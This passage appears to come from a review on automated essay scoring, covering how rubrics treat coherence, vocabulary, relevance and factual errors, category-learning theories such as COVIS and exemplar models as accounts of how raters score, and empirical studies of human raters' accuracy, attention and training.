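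No count of this kind measures coherence, so researchers generally rely on people's ratings or on models trained on them. The ELLIPSE rubric makes cohesion and coherence harder to separate, because its cohesion trait covers both linking devices and the logical order of ideas. *Evaluation of ChatGPT Feedback on ELL Writers' Coherence and Cohesion* (2023) uses the cohesion scores because the rubric has no separate criterion for coherence. A program that predicts those scores well may still be counting linking words. More links are not always better. The top IELTS description calls for cohesion that "attracts no attention", and ELLIPSE places essays with repetitive or mechanical links at 3 out of 5.

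Vocabulary has at least two measurable aspects. Lexical sophistication is the use of less common words, and lexical diversity is the use of many different ones. "Equitable transport necessitates subsidies. Subsidies necessitate equitable transport" is sophisticated but repetitive, while "We need more buses. Kids live far from school" is plain but repeats no words. The usual measure of diversity is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total. If "necessitate" and "necessitates" count as one word, the ratio is 4/8 for the first example and 9/9 for the second.

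The ratio of different words to total words tends to fall as an essay gets longer, because writers reuse words. If a student's first 100 words include 60 different ones and the next 100 add only 30 new ones, the ratio drops from 0.60 to 0.45, although the vocabulary is no worse. It is therefore safest to compare passages of the same length.

For sophistication, Wang and colleagues use the formula

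$$\text{LexSoph} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\log(f_i+1)}$$

where $N$ is the number of words in the essay and $f_i$ is how often the dictionary form of word $i$ occurs in a large collection of American English from the 1980s to the 2010s. A word that occurs a thousand times in the collection adds about twice as much as one that occurs a million times. A word that occurs only once adds about twenty times as much, so a few odd words can have a large effect. The formula has no value at all for a word that never occurs, because log 1 is zero. Many misspellings fall into this group, and anyone who applies the formula to student writing has to decide what to do with them.

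Neither measure covers whether a word fits, the quality most emphasized in rubrics. Under the SAT rubric, vocabulary should be "varied, accurate, and apt". When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo make a learner's essay more sophisticated, it changed "open my own personal store" to "inaugurate my own boutique". The new words are rarer, but a careful rater might well prefer the student's version.

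Relevance is whether the response deals with the task. A program can estimate it from how close the prompt and the response are in meaning, as Duolingo's content feature does. But if the prompt asks a question about buses, a response like *Buses come in many colours. The ones in London are red* might come out as fairly similar to the prompt without answering it. Human judgement of whether the response answers the question is a better standard, at least for checking the program. A rubric can also require relevance for any marks at all, instead of treating it as a matter of degree. An SAT essay on the wrong assignment got zero, however well written it was.

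Development is the detail, reasons and examples a writer adds to a point, and argument is whether these give the reader grounds to accept it. In *Our town should run more buses. The new ones could be blue, with forty seats and big windows*, the second sentence adds detail but no reason to run more buses. A simple measure is the share of an essay's claims that come with at least one reason or example. A person still has to judge whether the support is good, because a writer could otherwise raise the share with empty reasons such as "because it would be better". Length is a poor substitute, since the sentence about blue buses makes the essay longer without strengthening the case.

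### False statements

Rubrics and feature batteries differ most on factuality, which is whether an essay's statements are true. Kabra and colleagues include it among the features that a scorer must track. The SAT rubric does not mention it, and the guidance for SAT raters told them to overlook many factual errors.

Winerip (2005) quoted that guidance in the New York Times article *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors*. Raters were told, "You are scoring the writing, and not the correctness of facts." According to the guidance, writers may make factual errors that do not affect the quality of their essays, such as dating the start of the American Revolution to 1842 or describing *Anna Karenina* as an upbeat play by a French author called Joseph Conrad. Les Perelman, the critic who later tested e-rater with nonsense, had found a sample essay with a perfect 6 that described two shots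 at Fort Sumter in late 1862. The bombardment took place in early 1861 and involved some 4,000 shot and shells.

This policy is defensible. Students had 25 minutes, a broad question and nothing to consult. Raters read each essay once, in two to three minutes, and could not have checked its facts consistently. A rater who knew about the Civil War would have marked down an error about Fort Sumter but missed a similar one about Russian novels. Scores would then have depended partly on which rater a student got and how much history the student remembered, neither of which is writing ability. ETS similarly says that the GRE essay does not assess specific content knowledge.

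The case against ignoring factual errors starts from the rubric's requirement of "clearly appropriate examples, reasons, and other evidence". An invented fact is not evidence, and a test that never penalises one teaches students to make facts up. Perelman told Winerip that he would advise students to do so. In *New SAT*, an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, he argued that the task was the problem, because people rarely have to write so fast about something unfamiliar. In his view, college exams and most papers at work deal with material the writer knows. If he is right, the remedy is a different task, because stricter marking would only make the essay a test of general knowledge as well.

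ETS required accuracy in the TOEFL summary task but had no criterion for it in the test's other writing task. In the summary task, test takers read a passage, heard a lecture that disputed it, and had 20 minutes to explain how the lecture cast doubt on the reading. According to the directions in a practice set from ETS (2019), raters judged both the quality of the writing and how well it presented the lecture's points. Accuracy affected every level of the rubric from 5 to 2. A top response presented the information accurately, a response with minor inaccuracies could still get a 4, and one that significantly misrepresented important points from the lecture got a 2.

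This kind of accuracy means faithfulness to a source, which differs from truth. If a lecturer says something false, the task is still to report it as stated, and a test taker who substitutes the true fact has misreported the lecture. A scorer therefore needs the source as well as the essay to check this. A scorer that only compares statements with its general knowledge could penalise an essay for reporting the lecture correctly.

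The guidance for opinion essays excuses factual errors only if they do not affect the essay's quality, so a rater can still penalize those that do. An essay on perseverance is barely weakened if it misdates the American Revolution. But if a student argues that the French Revolution of 1789 inspired the American one, the argument fails once the date is corrected. A rater who noticed could reasonably lower the score for weak evidence without making factual accuracy part of the construct.

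A scorer should penalise a false statement if accuracy is one of the criteria and the task gave the writer the means to get the fact right, as in a history exam or an essay based on a source. It may also penalise a false statement that destroys the support for the writer's main point. It shouldn't penalise a passing mistake in a timed opinion essay written from memory.

| Task | False statement | Should the score fall? |
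|---|---|---|
| Timed opinion essay | A wrong date in an example that works without it | No |
| Timed opinion essay | A wrong date on which the whole argument depends | Probably, for weak evidence |
| Summary of a lecture | The opposite of what the lecturer said | Yes, if it concerns an important point |
| Summary of a lecture | A false claim that the lecturer did make | No, if the student reports it faithfully |

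When a tester inserts a false sentence into an essay, as Kabra and colleagues do, the sentence is often off topic as well, so a lower score might reflect poor relevance or coherence. Testers can better isolate the effect of a false statement by changing a fact already in the essay, such as a date, or by reversing a claim that the student took from the source.

### When the expected direction changes

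Whether a feature should raise or lower a score often depends on the test's rubric, though testers usually assume the direction is fixed. Rare words are the clearest example. The ELLIPSE rubric gives its top vocabulary score to writers who skilfully use "less common words", and Cambridge English's *Writing Assessment Criteria* include "less common lexis" at level C1, as long as the writer uses it appropriately. In a TOEFL email, where the criteria include politeness and register, a rare and literary word could lower the score, because a phrase like "I beseech you" is the wrong tone for a classmate. The rubric for the TOEFL summary task has no criterion for range of vocabulary, so rarity should make no difference unless it obscures the meaning. It should also make no difference in a test that doesn't score writing quality.

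The same change in wording can improve one essay and weaken another under a single rubric. ELLIPSE describes a vocabulary score of 3 partly as attempts at less common words "with some inaccuracy", and a score of 2 as a narrow range. An ambitious but slightly wrong word might therefore be an improvement for a writer at 2, but it is a flaw for a writer at 5. A tester who swaps in ill-fitting synonyms and expects every score to fall will count some correct scores as errors.

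Whether an extra paragraph should raise or lower a score depends on the essay and the task. The top PTE description sets a length of 200 to 300 words, so an extra paragraph helps an essay of 180 words and harms one of 290. Until September 2023, the GRE had two writing tasks. In one, test takers argued their own position on an issue, and in the other they analyzed someone else's argument. A paragraph of personal opinion was essential in the first, but in the second it could contribute to a score of only 2 out of 6 if it replaced analysis. Before running the test, a tester therefore needs to write down which way each alteration should move the score on each task, and sometimes at each score level.

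### What rubrics leave open

Rubrics are much better at listing features than at specifying how much of each a score requires. On the SAT rubric, for example, an essay needs "clear coherence" for a 6, "coherence" for a 5 and "some coherence" for a 4. A developer can't tell from these words how far a score should fall when someone swaps two paragraphs. Raters learn the boundaries between scores from benchmark essays and discussion, which the published rubric does not record.

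Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, provide some evidence of a gap between a rubric's wording and how raters score. They wrote their own version of the ELLIPSE criteria and gave it, without scored examples, to four automated judges, three of them large language models. On average, the judges agreed with one another at a QWK of 0.38 but with the human scores at only 0.18, and they scored essays lower than the raters did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that raters may follow conventions that the rubric does not state, though noise in the human scores or a tendency the judges share could also produce the pattern. A fifth judge, built specifically for classification, matched the human score exactly 51.0 per cent of the time, close to the 51.4 per cent for individual raters, so the rubric's wording may be enough for some systems.

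A rubric also cannot show whether raters follow it. The ELLIPSE raters had all taught English as a second language, and they trained on the rubric until they agreed acceptably well. When they scored independently, their kappas ranged from 0.52 for vocabulary to 0.60 for the overall score. Crossley and colleagues later removed 2,408 of the 8,890 essays because their ratings were not reliable enough.

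## Category learning as a model of how raters score

Raters learn what a phrase like "some coherence" means in practice by scoring sample essays and finding out whether experts agree with them. Psychologists call this category learning, in which people learn to sort things into classes from rules, examples or feedback. In essay scoring, the classes are the scores, such as 1 to 6. The rules are in the rubric, the examples are benchmark essays, and raters get feedback on their practice scores during training.

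Kabra and colleagues compare essay scoring to category learning when they argue that a scorer must respond to many features. But most research on category learning comes from experiments in which people sort simple pictures, and its findings may not apply to people reading essays.

### Rules and combinations

Ashby and Valentin (2017), in *Multiple Systems of Perceptual Category Learning*, distinguish two kinds of sorting task. People can solve a rule-based task by logical reasoning, making a separate decision about each relevant dimension and joining the decisions with words like "and" and "or". In an information-integration task, they have to combine two or more dimensions before making any decision, and they usually can't put the best strategy into words. Their example is deciding whether an X-ray shows a tumour, which radiologists need years of training to do well and can only partly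 explain.

Suppose organisation ($x$) and grammar ($y$) each run from 0 to 10, and a rater only has to pass or fail each essay. The table compares three ways of deciding.

| Essay ($x$, $y$) | Pass if $x > 6$ | Pass if $x > 6$ and $y > 6$ | Pass if $x + y > 12$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 2) | Pass | Fail | Fail (11) |
| (5, 8) | Fail | Fail | Pass (13) |
| (8, 8) | Pass | Pass | Pass (16) |
| (4, 4) | Fail | Fail | Fail (8) |

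The first two methods are rule-based. A rater who uses $x > 6$ ignores grammar, and one who requires both qualities to exceed 6 still judges them separately. With the boundary $x + y > 12$, good grammar can make up for weak organisation, so the rater has to consider the two together. A rater who uses $x > 6$ and one who uses $x + y > 12$ disagree about both (9, 2) and (5, 8). All three methods give the same results for (8, 8) and (4, 4), so such essays can't show which method a rater is using.

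The formula $x + y > 12$ is a rule that anyone can state, but in laboratory tasks the dimensions have no common unit, so nobody can add them up this way. The same is true of a rater who forms one overall impression of an essay. A LanguageCert rater, however, adds up separate trait scores, which is an explicit procedure and doesn't require the kind of judgement that radiologists struggle to describe. Information integration therefore describes holistic scoring more plausibly than it describes adding up trait scores, although a rater may still need it to arrive at each trait score.

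### Striped discs and the two-system theory

In a typical experiment, people see a disc with light and dark stripes, assign it to category A or B, and find out whether they were right. They repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. The discs differ only in the width and angle of their stripes. In the rule-based version, discs with narrow stripes belong to A and discs with wide stripes to B, and the angle is irrelevant. In the information-integration version, the experimenter in effect rotates the boundary between the categories by 45 degrees, so that both width and angle matter and no simple verbal rule separates A from B.

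The categories are almost equally far apart in the two versions, yet people learn the rule-based version much faster. Ashby and Valentin report that pigeons learn both versions equally well and at the same rate. If the other version were simply harder, pigeons should struggle with it even more than people do. Macaques and capuchin monkeys, like people, learn the rule-based version faster, so the advantage may not depend on language.

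Ashby and Valentin explain these results with COVIS (Competition between Verbal and Implicit Systems), a 1998 theory. It holds that people have two learning systems, which compete to control each response. The explicit system keeps a rule in working memory, tests it against feedback and replaces it if it fails. When the system finds the right rule, performance often improves suddenly. The procedural system gradually links groups of similar stimuli to responses. It depends on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, where dopamine strengthens recently active connections after a success.

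The procedural system learns only if dopamine arrives while the brain still holds a trace of the stimulus, so COVIS predicts that feedback timing should matter much more in information-integration tasks than in rule-based ones. Ashby and Valentin review several experiments that support this. Information-integration learning was best when feedback came half a second after the response, and delays of 2.5 seconds or more impaired it. Delays of up to 10 seconds had no effect on rule-based learning.

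The table sets some of the laboratory findings beside the nearest situation in essay scoring. The last column is only an analogy.

| Condition | Rule-based task | Information-integration task | Nearest situation for a rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | People can learn some tasks | No evidence that people can learn | Live scoring without checks |
| Seeing items with the answers, instead of guessing | No worse than learning from feedback | Worse than learning from feedback | Reading benchmark essays with their scores |
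| Feedback after 2.5 seconds or more | Unaffected, up to 10 seconds | Worse | Waiting for a trainer's comments |
| Feedback after every six items | Unaffected | Worse | Discussing a batch of practice essays |

If raters' overall judgements depended on the procedural system, reading benchmark essays and discussing them in batches should be a poor way to train them. A program that showed the correct score immediately after each practice score should work better. A testing company could check this by training one group of raters with each method.

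Raters learn some things they can put into words. In *Learning To Rate Essays* (1994), novices' written definitions of score levels became more like those of experienced scorers after three days of scoring. Other work treats raters as learners without assuming two systems. In *Simulations of Thought* (2018), Moon, Finn and colleagues describe fitting models of learning and forgetting to data from GRE and TOEFL raters, whose performance depended on the gaps between scoring sessions.

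### The dispute over two systems

Critics of COVIS argue that a single explicit system can explain the results. They mainly object that the standard comparison is unfair, because the rule-based task has one relevant dimension and the information-integration task has two. The second dimension makes greater demands on memory, so anything that makes learning harder might impair learning more on the information-integration task.

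A better comparison would be with a rule that also uses two dimensions, such as "short, upright lines belong in A and all others in B". Le Pelley, Newell and Nosofsky made this comparison, giving feedback after every six items. The deferred feedback harmed learning of this rule about as much as it harmed information integration. This suggests that deferring feedback affected the harder tasks rather than one particular learning system.

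*The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) repeated this experiment and the earlier one by Smith and colleagues that had supported COVIS. Smith and colleagues had used rectangles of dots that varied in size and density, while Le Pelley and colleagues had used lines that varied in length and angle. Edmunds and colleagues reproduced both results and then tried the two-part rule with the dots. The figures below are average accuracy over the last 100 of 600 trials, excluding people who scored below 60 per cent on those trials.

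| Experiment with dots | Task | Immediate feedback | Deferred feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | One-part rule | 85% | 84% |
| First | Information integration | 82% | 71% |
| Second | Two-part rule | 76% | 72% |
| Second | Information integration | 84% | 70% |
| Repeat of second | Two-part rule | 75% | 72% |
| Repeat of second | Information integration | 82% | 70% |

Deferred feedback reduced accuracy on both two-dimensional tasks when the stimuli were lines, with no sign that it affected one task more than the other. When the stimuli were dots, accuracy fell clearly more on the information-integration task, even though both tasks had two relevant dimensions. The critics' account does not readily explain the result with dots, and COVIS in its current form does not explain why lines should be different. Edmunds and colleagues suggest that the relevant dimensions of the dots may be harder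 to pick out and that people may fall back on a one-part rule, but they note that this should have affected the information-integration task too.

A two-part rule is the laboratory task closest to a rubric's description of a score level. If replacing lines with dots can change the effect of feedback on such a rule, it is risky to assume that any of these findings will carry over to essays. The number of categories may matter too, and essay scales nearly always have more than two scores. *The ubiquity of selective attention in the processing of feedback* reports that rule-based and information-integration tasks differed on most measures in a dataset with two categories, but not in one with four.

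### Prototypes and exemplars

COVIS concerns the brain systems people use to learn categories, while prototype and exemplar accounts concern what people compare a new item with. In a prototype account, a rater compares each new essay with a mental average of the essays in each category. In an exemplar account, the rater compares it with each essay they remember. *Identifying Strategy Use in Category Learning Tasks* (Donkin, Newell and colleagues, 2014) treats both as forms of information integration because, in both, people compare items on all their dimensions at once.

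For a choice between pass and fail, the basic prototype model gives

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{e^{-c\,d_{\text{pass}}}}{e^{-c\,d_{\text{pass}}} + e^{-c\,d_{\text{fail}}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{pass}}$ and $d_{\text{fail}}$ are the distances from the new essay to the average passing and failing essays, and $c$ controls how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. Suppose the average passing essay is at (8, 8), the average failing essay is at (4, 4), and the rater pays equal attention to organisation and grammar. The points equally distant from the two averages form the line $x + y = 12$, which is the boundary in the earlier example. A rater who compares essays with the two averages could therefore sort them the same way as one who adds up organisation and grammar. The essay at (5, 8) is closer to the passing average, and the essay at (9, 2) is closer to the failing one.

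The exemplar model replaces each similarity to an average with the sum of the similarities to every remembered essay in the category. This matters when one benchmark essay is unusual. Suppose a rater has studied ten failing essays at (4, 4), nine passing essays at (8, 8), and one passing essay at (9, 3), which experts admired for its organisation despite its grammar. The unusual essay moves the passing average only slightly, to (8.1, 7.5). With $c = 1$, the prototype model gives a new essay at (9, 2) a 45 per cent chance of passing. The exemplar model gives it an 89 per cent chance because the new essay is very similar to the unusual benchmark.

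If raters work from exemplars, the choice of benchmark essays can change scores even when the rubric stays the same. A single well-organised benchmark essay with poor grammar could make raters more lenient towards similar essays. The same may apply to some scoring programs. Memory-Nets, one of the five scorers that Kabra and colleagues tested, stores sample responses for each grade and uses them to score new ones, so it works much like an exemplar model.

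### Where the claim about essay scoring comes from

Kabra and colleagues write that cognitive studies have "characterized AES models as information-integration models". The quotation is about automated essay scoring (AES) systems, but an argument about what human scoring depends on needs evidence about people. Kabra and colleagues cite the 26-chapter *Handbook of Automated Scoring* (Yan, Rupp and Foltz, 2020) without giving a chapter or page.

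The claim most likely comes from the handbook chapter *Cognitive Foundations of Automated Scoring* (Bauer and Zapata-Rivera, 2020). Its ETS catalogue record lists "Human Raters", "Machine Learning" and "Categorization" among its subjects, so the chapter probably covers both people and programs, but subject headings can't confirm that it describes either as information integrators. The handbook also has a chapter on human raters, *Human Scoring with Automated Scoring in Mind* (Wolfe, 2020). The claim's origin is therefore unconfirmed, and the citation alone is weak support for any view of how people score.

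The claim that a scorer combines information before assigning a score is often true of machines, but not very informative. According to Barkaoui and Woodworth, automated scoring systems usually compute a score from a linear weighting of linguistic features. Such a program combines information first because its developers designed it that way, which doesn't show that essays have to be scored like this.

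The claim that raters combine features before they decide needs evidence, and the example from Kabra and colleagues suggests the opposite. To get a 3, their sample essay must have a clear aim, structured claims, appropriate evidence and rebuttals of the major counterarguments. This is a rule-based category by Ashby and Valentin's definition, because the rater can check each requirement separately and join the answers with "and". The two-part rule in the table above has the same form.

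The claim is easier to defend if raters integrate information within each requirement. To decide whether an aim is clear, a rater may have to weigh the wording, the position of the main statement and how well the rest of the essay fits it, and may find the judgment hard to explain. The rater could then apply the four-part rule explicitly to these judgments. Scoring would involve both kinds of process, which is probably more realistic than either alone.

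A mixture of rules and integration is hard to reconcile with the laboratory evidence. Ashby and Valentin describe two experiments in which people had to switch between the two from one item to the next to do well. In the first, only 2 of 53 people showed any sign of switching. In the second, which gave more cues about when to switch, 51 of 123 succeeded. Raters have much longer for each essay than people in these experiments had for each item, so they may find switching easier. If they do find it hard, some may rely only on rules or only on integration, and two raters with the same rubric could then score differently.

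### How hard it is to identify a strategy

Researchers can't tell from performance alone which strategy people use. Donkin and colleagues demonstrated this with 62 psychology students, who learned to sort lines of different lengths and angles into four categories. The best strategy was to integrate length and angle. After 400 training trials with feedback, the students sorted another 249 lines. About half were familiar, and the rest were new lines from parts of the range where rules and integration lead to different answers. The students got no feedback on the new lines, so they could not learn from them.

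Donkin and colleagues then fitted 27 models to each student's answers. Fourteen represented different rules, twelve represented forms of integration, including prototypes and exemplars, and one represented guessing. They compared the models with a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Integration clearly explained the answers better for 30 students (48 per cent), and a rule did for 17. For the other 15, the best rule model and the best integration model were too close to separate. Researchers following the usual practice, with fewer models, no new lines and no allowance for uncertainty, would have classed 89 per cent of the students as integrators.

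The students who seemed to use rules sorted 76 per cent of the familiar lines correctly, compared with 79 per cent for the integrators, a difference too small to be conclusive. Their rules were not the ones that researchers usually test, and only one student's answers fitted best with either of the two standard rule models. Edmunds and colleagues considered methods of identifying strategies too unreliable to use on their own data.

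Essays make this problem worse because most are about equally good on both qualities, more like (8, 8) or (4, 4) than (9, 2), so a rater who looks only at organisation will mostly agree with one who combines both qualities. A close fit between raters' scores and a weighted sum of features therefore doesn't establish that the raters used a weighted sum. To find out, a researcher needs essays that are strong in one quality and weak in the other, such as a well-organised essay full of grammatical errors. A researcher can make these by altering existing essays, and they would serve the same purpose as the new lines did for Donkin and colleagues.

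### From discs to ordered scores

In category-learning experiments with striped discs, the experimenter knows exactly how wide the stripes are, and people can see the width at a glance. A rater has to read and understand an essay before judging its organisation. *Where Student Teachers Struggle* describes the rater's task as processing content, organisation and language use at the same time while diagnosing what the student needs. Raters also bring years of reading to their training and can discuss their reasons with one another, whereas people in disc experiments start with no experience of the categories and learn mainly from being told whether they were right or wrong.

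Essay scores also have an order, unlike the categories in a disc experiment. Those categories are only names, so confusing A with D is no worse than confusing A with B. On an essay scale, a larger error is worse, which is why QWK penalises it more. A pure classification model ignores this order, but measurement models usually account for it. For example, *Joint Item Response Models for Manual and Automatic Scores* treats the human score as an ordered category related to the test taker's ability, and the automatic score as an imperfect measure of the human score.

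Psychologists have another set of models for ordered judgements, in which a person estimates a quantity from several cues. Someone might estimate the price of a house from its size, age and location. A simple version for essays is

$$\text{score} = 1 + 0.3x + 0.2y$$

If organisation and grammar are each rated from 0 to 10, the formula 1 + 0.3 × organisation + 0.2 × grammar gives scores from 1 to 6. An essay with 9 for organisation and 2 for grammar gets 1 + 2.7 + 0.4 = 4.1, and one with 5 for organisation and 8 for grammar gets 1 + 1.5 + 1.6 = 4.1. Both round to 4, although the first essay gets most of its points from organisation and the second gets slightly more from grammar.

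Exemplar models can also produce ordered scores, if the rater averages the scores of remembered essays, weighting each by its similarity to the new essay. If a new essay is three times as similar to a benchmark essay scored 4 as to one scored 2, its score is (3 × 4 + 1 × 2) ÷ 4 = 3.5. Raters still learn from examples in this model, but the scores are not treated as unrelated classes. Judgement from cues is probably a better general model of scoring, while category learning suits decisions about classes, such as whether an essay is off topic and should get zero.

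### What this means for testing a scorer

If raters combine features, a feature battery should test trade-offs between features as well as single features. Under the formula above, two extra points for organisation make up for three lost points for grammar, so an essay with 6 for organisation and 6 for grammar gets 4.0, and so does one with 8 for organisation and 3 for grammar. A rule that requires at least 5 on both qualities for a score of 4 would put the second essay below 4. A tester can distinguish the formula from the rule by improving an essay's organisation while damaging its grammar, then comparing the new score with the original.

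Damaging only the grammar is less informative. Turning an essay at (6, 6) into one at (6, 3) should lower the score under both the formula and the rule. The battery that Kabra and colleagues propose applies one kind of damage at a time, so it can detect a scorer that ignores grammar, but it can't easily show whether good organisation compensates for bad grammar. Comparing the size of the drop across many essays helps somewhat. Under a simple weighted sum, the same loss of grammar lowers every essay's score by the same amount before rounding, whereas under a rule with minimum requirements, it lowers the score only when an essay drops below the minimum.

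The rubric determines whether a strength in one feature should fully offset a weakness in another. This would be correct on LanguageCert but a fault on the SAT essay. Altering two features at once is harder than altering one, because improving the organisation may also improve the coherence.

Developers can't use these theories to decide which features belong in the score, so they still have to choose features based on the construct. The theories start from a list of dimensions and describe how people combine them, and the equations would fit just as well if $x$ were neatness of handwriting and $y$ were essay length. The full prototype model also has an attention weight for each dimension, but researchers estimate these weights from people's answers, so the weights describe only those people.

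## What studies of raters at work have found

The category-learning account needs evidence from real scoring because scoring an essay differs in many ways from sorting striped discs. Researchers have recorded what raters say and look at while they score, tracked their accuracy, and compared the separate scores they give for different qualities. The findings are also relevant to whether raters' scores are a sound standard for training a scoring program.

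### What raters do while they read

Wolfe (2005), in *Uncovering Rater's Cognitive Processing and Focus Using Think-Aloud Protocols*, asked 36 raters to think aloud as they scored 24 stories by American tenth-graders on a six-point scale. To choose them, Wolfe ranked 60 raters working on a large testing programme by how closely their scores matched other raters' scores, then took 12 from each third of the ranking.

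| | Top third | Middle third | Bottom third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with other raters (intraclass correlation) | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Times a rater announced a score before finishing an essay | 0.42 | 8.33 | 6.33 |
| Share of evaluative comments made during reading | 6% | 31% | 24% |
| Share made after reading but before scoring | 57% | 34% | 33% |
| Share that used the rubric's vocabulary | 47% | 34% | 34% |
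| Qualities mentioned per essay, out of four | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The raters who agreed most with others usually read the whole essay, reviewed it and then chose a score. The rest more often judged as they read and revised their view. Wolfe concludes that the group with the highest agreement also considered the four qualities (mechanics, organisation, storytelling and style) more equally. The evidence for this is weaker, since all three groups mentioned about the same number of qualities, though the group with the lowest agreement gave more of its comments to storytelling (50 per cent against 44).

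The second part of *Learning To Rate Essays*, an earlier study, conflicts with one of these findings. Three better and three poorer scorers thought aloud about three essays, and the better ones stopped more often to comment while reading. One unusual scorer could produce that result in so small a group, so the 2005 figures deserve more weight.

It is hard to tell from think-aloud data whether the top group was integrating information or applying rules. Waiting until the end before deciding suggests integration, but these raters also used the rubric's own words most, as raters applying rules would. If people struggle to put an integration strategy into words, a rater who has already formed an overall impression may borrow phrases from the rubric to explain it.

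Wolfe calls the top group "proficient", but the ranking measured agreement with colleagues, so raters who all shared the same mistaken habit would also rank high.

### How the order of a rubric affects attention

In *The Effects of Primacy on Rater Cognition*, Ballard (2017) tested whether the order of a rubric's categories changes how people use it. Ballard trained 31 undergraduates as novice raters of essays by English learners. One group's rubric ran from content on the left through organisation, vocabulary and language use to mechanics on the right. The other group's had the same text with the categories in reverse order. Everyone scored the same 20 essays, then returned five weeks later, trained on the other rubric and scored them again. They read the essays on paper and the rubric on a screen that tracked their eye movements.

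According to Ballard, a category's position in the rubric affected how much attention raters paid to it, how much of it they remembered, how important they thought it was and how severely they scored it. These effects were clearest at the beginning and end of the rubric. How severely a rater scored the first category also affected their scores in later categories.

The results on memory and importance are less consistent. After five weeks, raters who had seen content first could reproduce 33 per cent of that category, compared with 15 per cent for those who had seen it last. Mechanics showed the opposite pattern, with raters who had seen it first remembering 38 per cent of it and those who had seen it last remembering 55 per cent. On a ten-point scale of importance, the group with mechanics first rated mechanics 0.8 points higher than the other group did, but it had already rated mechanics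 1.0 point higher before anyone saw a rubric.

The effect on severity matters most for automated scoring because it changes the scores. A score that depends on page layout contains construct-irrelevant variance, and adding a second rater wouldn't reveal the problem if both raters used the same page. A program trained on their scores would learn the effect too. Ballard suggests software that asks raters to score one category at a time, in random order.

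Prototype and exemplar models are consistent with these results because they allow a rater to give some qualities more attention than others. Ballard's simpler explanation, that people's attention declines as they work through a list, is also consistent with them.

The expert raters who helped Ballard prepare the materials admitted that they considered capitalisation and relevance to the prompt, although the rubric mentioned neither. Ballard added both to the rubric. Otherwise, a program that copied these raters would have responded to features that the published criteria did not mention.

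### Learning to score, and forgetting

In *Learning To Rate Essays*, six novices came to define score levels more like experienced scorers did, but that is a small number, and a better definition doesn't guarantee better scoring. *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment* (Attali, 2016) compared the scores themselves. Attali recruited 48 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and had them score 20 essays from a college-level test, showing them the correct score after each one. Training took 32 minutes on average, including less than five minutes on the rubric and other materials before they started scoring.

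Eighteen people passed, and 14 of them then scored another 100 essays without feedback. Attali compared them with 16 raters who had at least nine months' experience and had scored thousands of essays. The table shows the main results.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation with the average score of the experienced raters | 0.77 for new raters, 0.88 for experienced raters |
| Correlation with the score for another essay by the same student | No clear difference |
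| Correlation with a test of reading and verbal reasoning | No clear difference |
| Correlation with essay length | Higher for experienced raters |

The first comparison favours the experienced raters, because their own scores went into the average. The next two use evidence from outside the group, and in those, raters with half an hour of training did about as well as raters with months of work behind them.

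Attali suggests that the feedback helped trainees find the boundaries between scores or build up exemplars of each level. That fits the category-learning account, and under COVIS, immediate feedback suits information integration. But no group trained by another method, such as reading benchmark essays with their scores, so the study doesn't show that the feedback was the reason trainees succeeded. The pass mark also removed 30 of the 48 trainees, and some of the remaining 18 may have succeeded because they already judged essays much as the experts did.

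Untrained readers agree far less than trained ones. Attali cites a 1961 study in which 53 readers from several professions scored 300 essays on a nine-point scale, and 94 per cent of the essays received at least seven different scores. Training raters and rejecting those who score differently seems to explain much of the consistency of modern scoring. Raters' scores are therefore a usable standard for one testing programme's definition of good writing, but a poor guide to what readers in general value.

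Choi and Wolfe (2020), in *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training*, found that new raters became more accurate on average as they gained experience, although individuals progressed differently. An extra training session with a mentor raised accuracy by about 6 per cent on calibration essays, which raters must score accurately before they can start work, and by less on the essays supervisors used to monitor live scoring.

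In *Applying Cognitive Theory to the Human Essay Rating Process*, Finn, Arslan and Walsh (2020) found that raters of TOEFL and GRE essays became less accurate as the number of days between scoring sessions increased, both in calibration and on pre-scored essays mixed in with live ones. This is consistent with nearly any theory of scoring, since a rater might forget the wording of a rule or a benchmark essay, or lose a practised sense of where one score ends and the next begins.

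For a model trained on raters' scores, the direction of the errors matters more than their cause. If raters who return from a break are too generous as often as they are too harsh, a model trained on thousands of essays will average out most of their errors. If they all become more generous, the model's scores will be higher as well.

### Which responses raters score inaccurately

Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, studied errors on a much larger scale. In 2017, 1,329 raters scored short written responses from students in 11 American states and territories on a scale from 0 to 2. Experts had already scored 15,087 of these responses, which were mixed in with the rest. Across 644,670 scores for the pre-scored responses, raters differed from the experts by an average of 0.15 points, equivalent to misjudging about one response in seven by a point.

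Differences between raters accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and differences between responses accounted for 22 per cent. Another 71 per cent was unexplained variation from one score to the next. Experienced raters were no more accurate than new ones, and teachers and people with higher degrees were no more accurate than other raters. Choi and Wolfe's raters did improve with experience, but they were new and scored full essays. Scoring short answers on a three-point scale may leave raters less to learn.

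To find out what made a response difficult, Palermo measured its features with Project Essay Grade, the modern descendant of Page's program. Four features went with larger errors:

- more varied sentence structures
- more sophisticated vocabulary
- more words that link events in time
- more related words in neighbouring sentences

Responses with more varied vocabulary were easier to score accurately. All these effects were modest. Together with the type of task and the students' grade level, the text features explained 13 per cent of the variation in accuracy between responses, or roughly 3 per cent of all the variation in accuracy.

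Sophisticated words, varied sentences and cohesion make answers harder to score, even though many rubrics reward these qualities. One possible reason is that answers with these qualities more often fall near the boundary between a 1 and a 2, while a very weak answer is easy to recognise as a 0. Models of category learning predict more errors near boundaries, but Palermo did not measure how close each response was to a boundary.

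Answers by students in grades 3 to 5 were harder to score, and Palermo suggests that this was because they were more idiosyncratic and looked less like the benchmark responses, as one would expect from an exemplar account. Answers to research questions were easier to score than answers to writing tasks. Raters had a separate rubric for each research question but only a general one for each type of writing, so explicit rules probably help when they are specific enough.

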